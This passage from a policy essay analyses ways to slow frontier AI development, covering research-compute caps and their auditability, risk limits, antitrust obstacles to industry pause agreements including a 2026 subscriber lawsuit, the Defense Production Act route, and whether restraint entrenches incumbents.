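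Larsen and Dean worry most that a company could use someone else's computing power or label capabilities research as something harmless. They think the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could bring the error down to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15%, the cap, could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than allowed. They suggest first reporting the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving them to a channel with heavier penalties, such as financial disclosures.

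In Lifland and colleagues' earlier proposal, at least 70% of computing power would serve customers and 25% would go to safety research. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety, because a company would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety work if its competitors could read it.

The same proposal includes a limit on risk, and its example for existential risk is 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so a regulator would have to set the limit far lower.

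Larsen and Dean's cap is meant to delay new capabilities and would move computing power towards customers. In Gan's model, most of the safety benefit comes from moving computing power the other way, from customers to safety research, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

A cap also makes it easier for new developers to enter unless it covers them too. Under a 15% cap on its December 2025 total, OpenAI could use about 260,000 H100 equivalents for capabilities research. An uncapped entrant would need only that much compute in total to match it. FutureSearch forecasts that Safe Superintelligence will have 0.29 gigawatts in 2028, which is 15% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI will have grown by then, but a cap that applied only to today's leaders would still give new companies a large advantage.

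### When an agreement is illegal

Unless a law requires or permits it, an agreement between developers to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to restrict output, American courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, and an agreement to release better models later looks similar.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which it argued would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry can't exempt itself because it thinks competition is dangerous.

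Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, and each may decide on its own to slow down. A conditional commitment is legally riskier, because "we will pause if you pause" is an offer, and if a rival accepts, the two companies have made an agreement. Irving's trial pause is safer, though a court might still interpret the announcement as an invitation to rivals.

Cutting off an outsider raises a similar problem. Nvidia can usually choose its customers, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked it to stop supplying Meta, Meta could sue all four for organising a boycott. A coalition therefore can't safely make up for a missing American developer by recruiting that developer's suppliers. Governments can order suppliers to refuse, as they do with export controls. The suppliers then don't have to be willing members, although they do have to report honestly where their chips go.

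#### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the company heads endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the public endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, carried by Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026).

The endorsements were too vague to restrain the companies, but their vagueness should help the companies in court. A precise promise would restrain them more but also expose them to greater legal risk.

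Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right. OpenAI can admit evaluators, improve its filters and share what it learns about a dangerous flaw without agreeing to limit anything it sells. An agreement among developers to limit how fast they develop AI is much harder to defend under antitrust law without government approval.

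Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks the authorities won't challenge. They could still face private lawsuits like the subscribers', so guidance would probably encourage work on safeguards more than agreements on speed.

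The Defense Production Act may already offer a legal route that doesn't require a new antitrust exemption. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The administration would have to decide that slowing AI serves national defence, which seems unlikely while it regards speed as an advantage over China.

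### Whether restraint protects incumbents

Some critics think the companies are using safety as an excuse to limit competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting AI rules.

Leading developers could benefit from some forms of restraint. A limit on the pace of development spares them an expensive race, and mandatory tests cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new one. A company that sincerely believes AI is dangerous can still prefer the rule that suits it best.

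The effect on competition depends on the rule. If a law limits every developer at the frontier to 5 points of progress a month while those further back may gain 10, the followers catch up and the leaders lose their advantage. A 15% cap on everyone's research computing leaves the ranking mostly unchanged, because OpenAI would still have almost three times as much for research as SpaceXAI. Denying chips or models to outsiders favours incumbents most, because they would decide who may compete with them.

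The charge is therefore strongest against a private boycott and weakest against a public speed limit that applies to every frontier developer. Exempting small companies from the costly requirements would reduce the burden on new entrants, but the exemption has to depend on what their models can do. Under a revenue test like the one in SB 53, a company that has raised several billion dollars but has no revenue counts as small.
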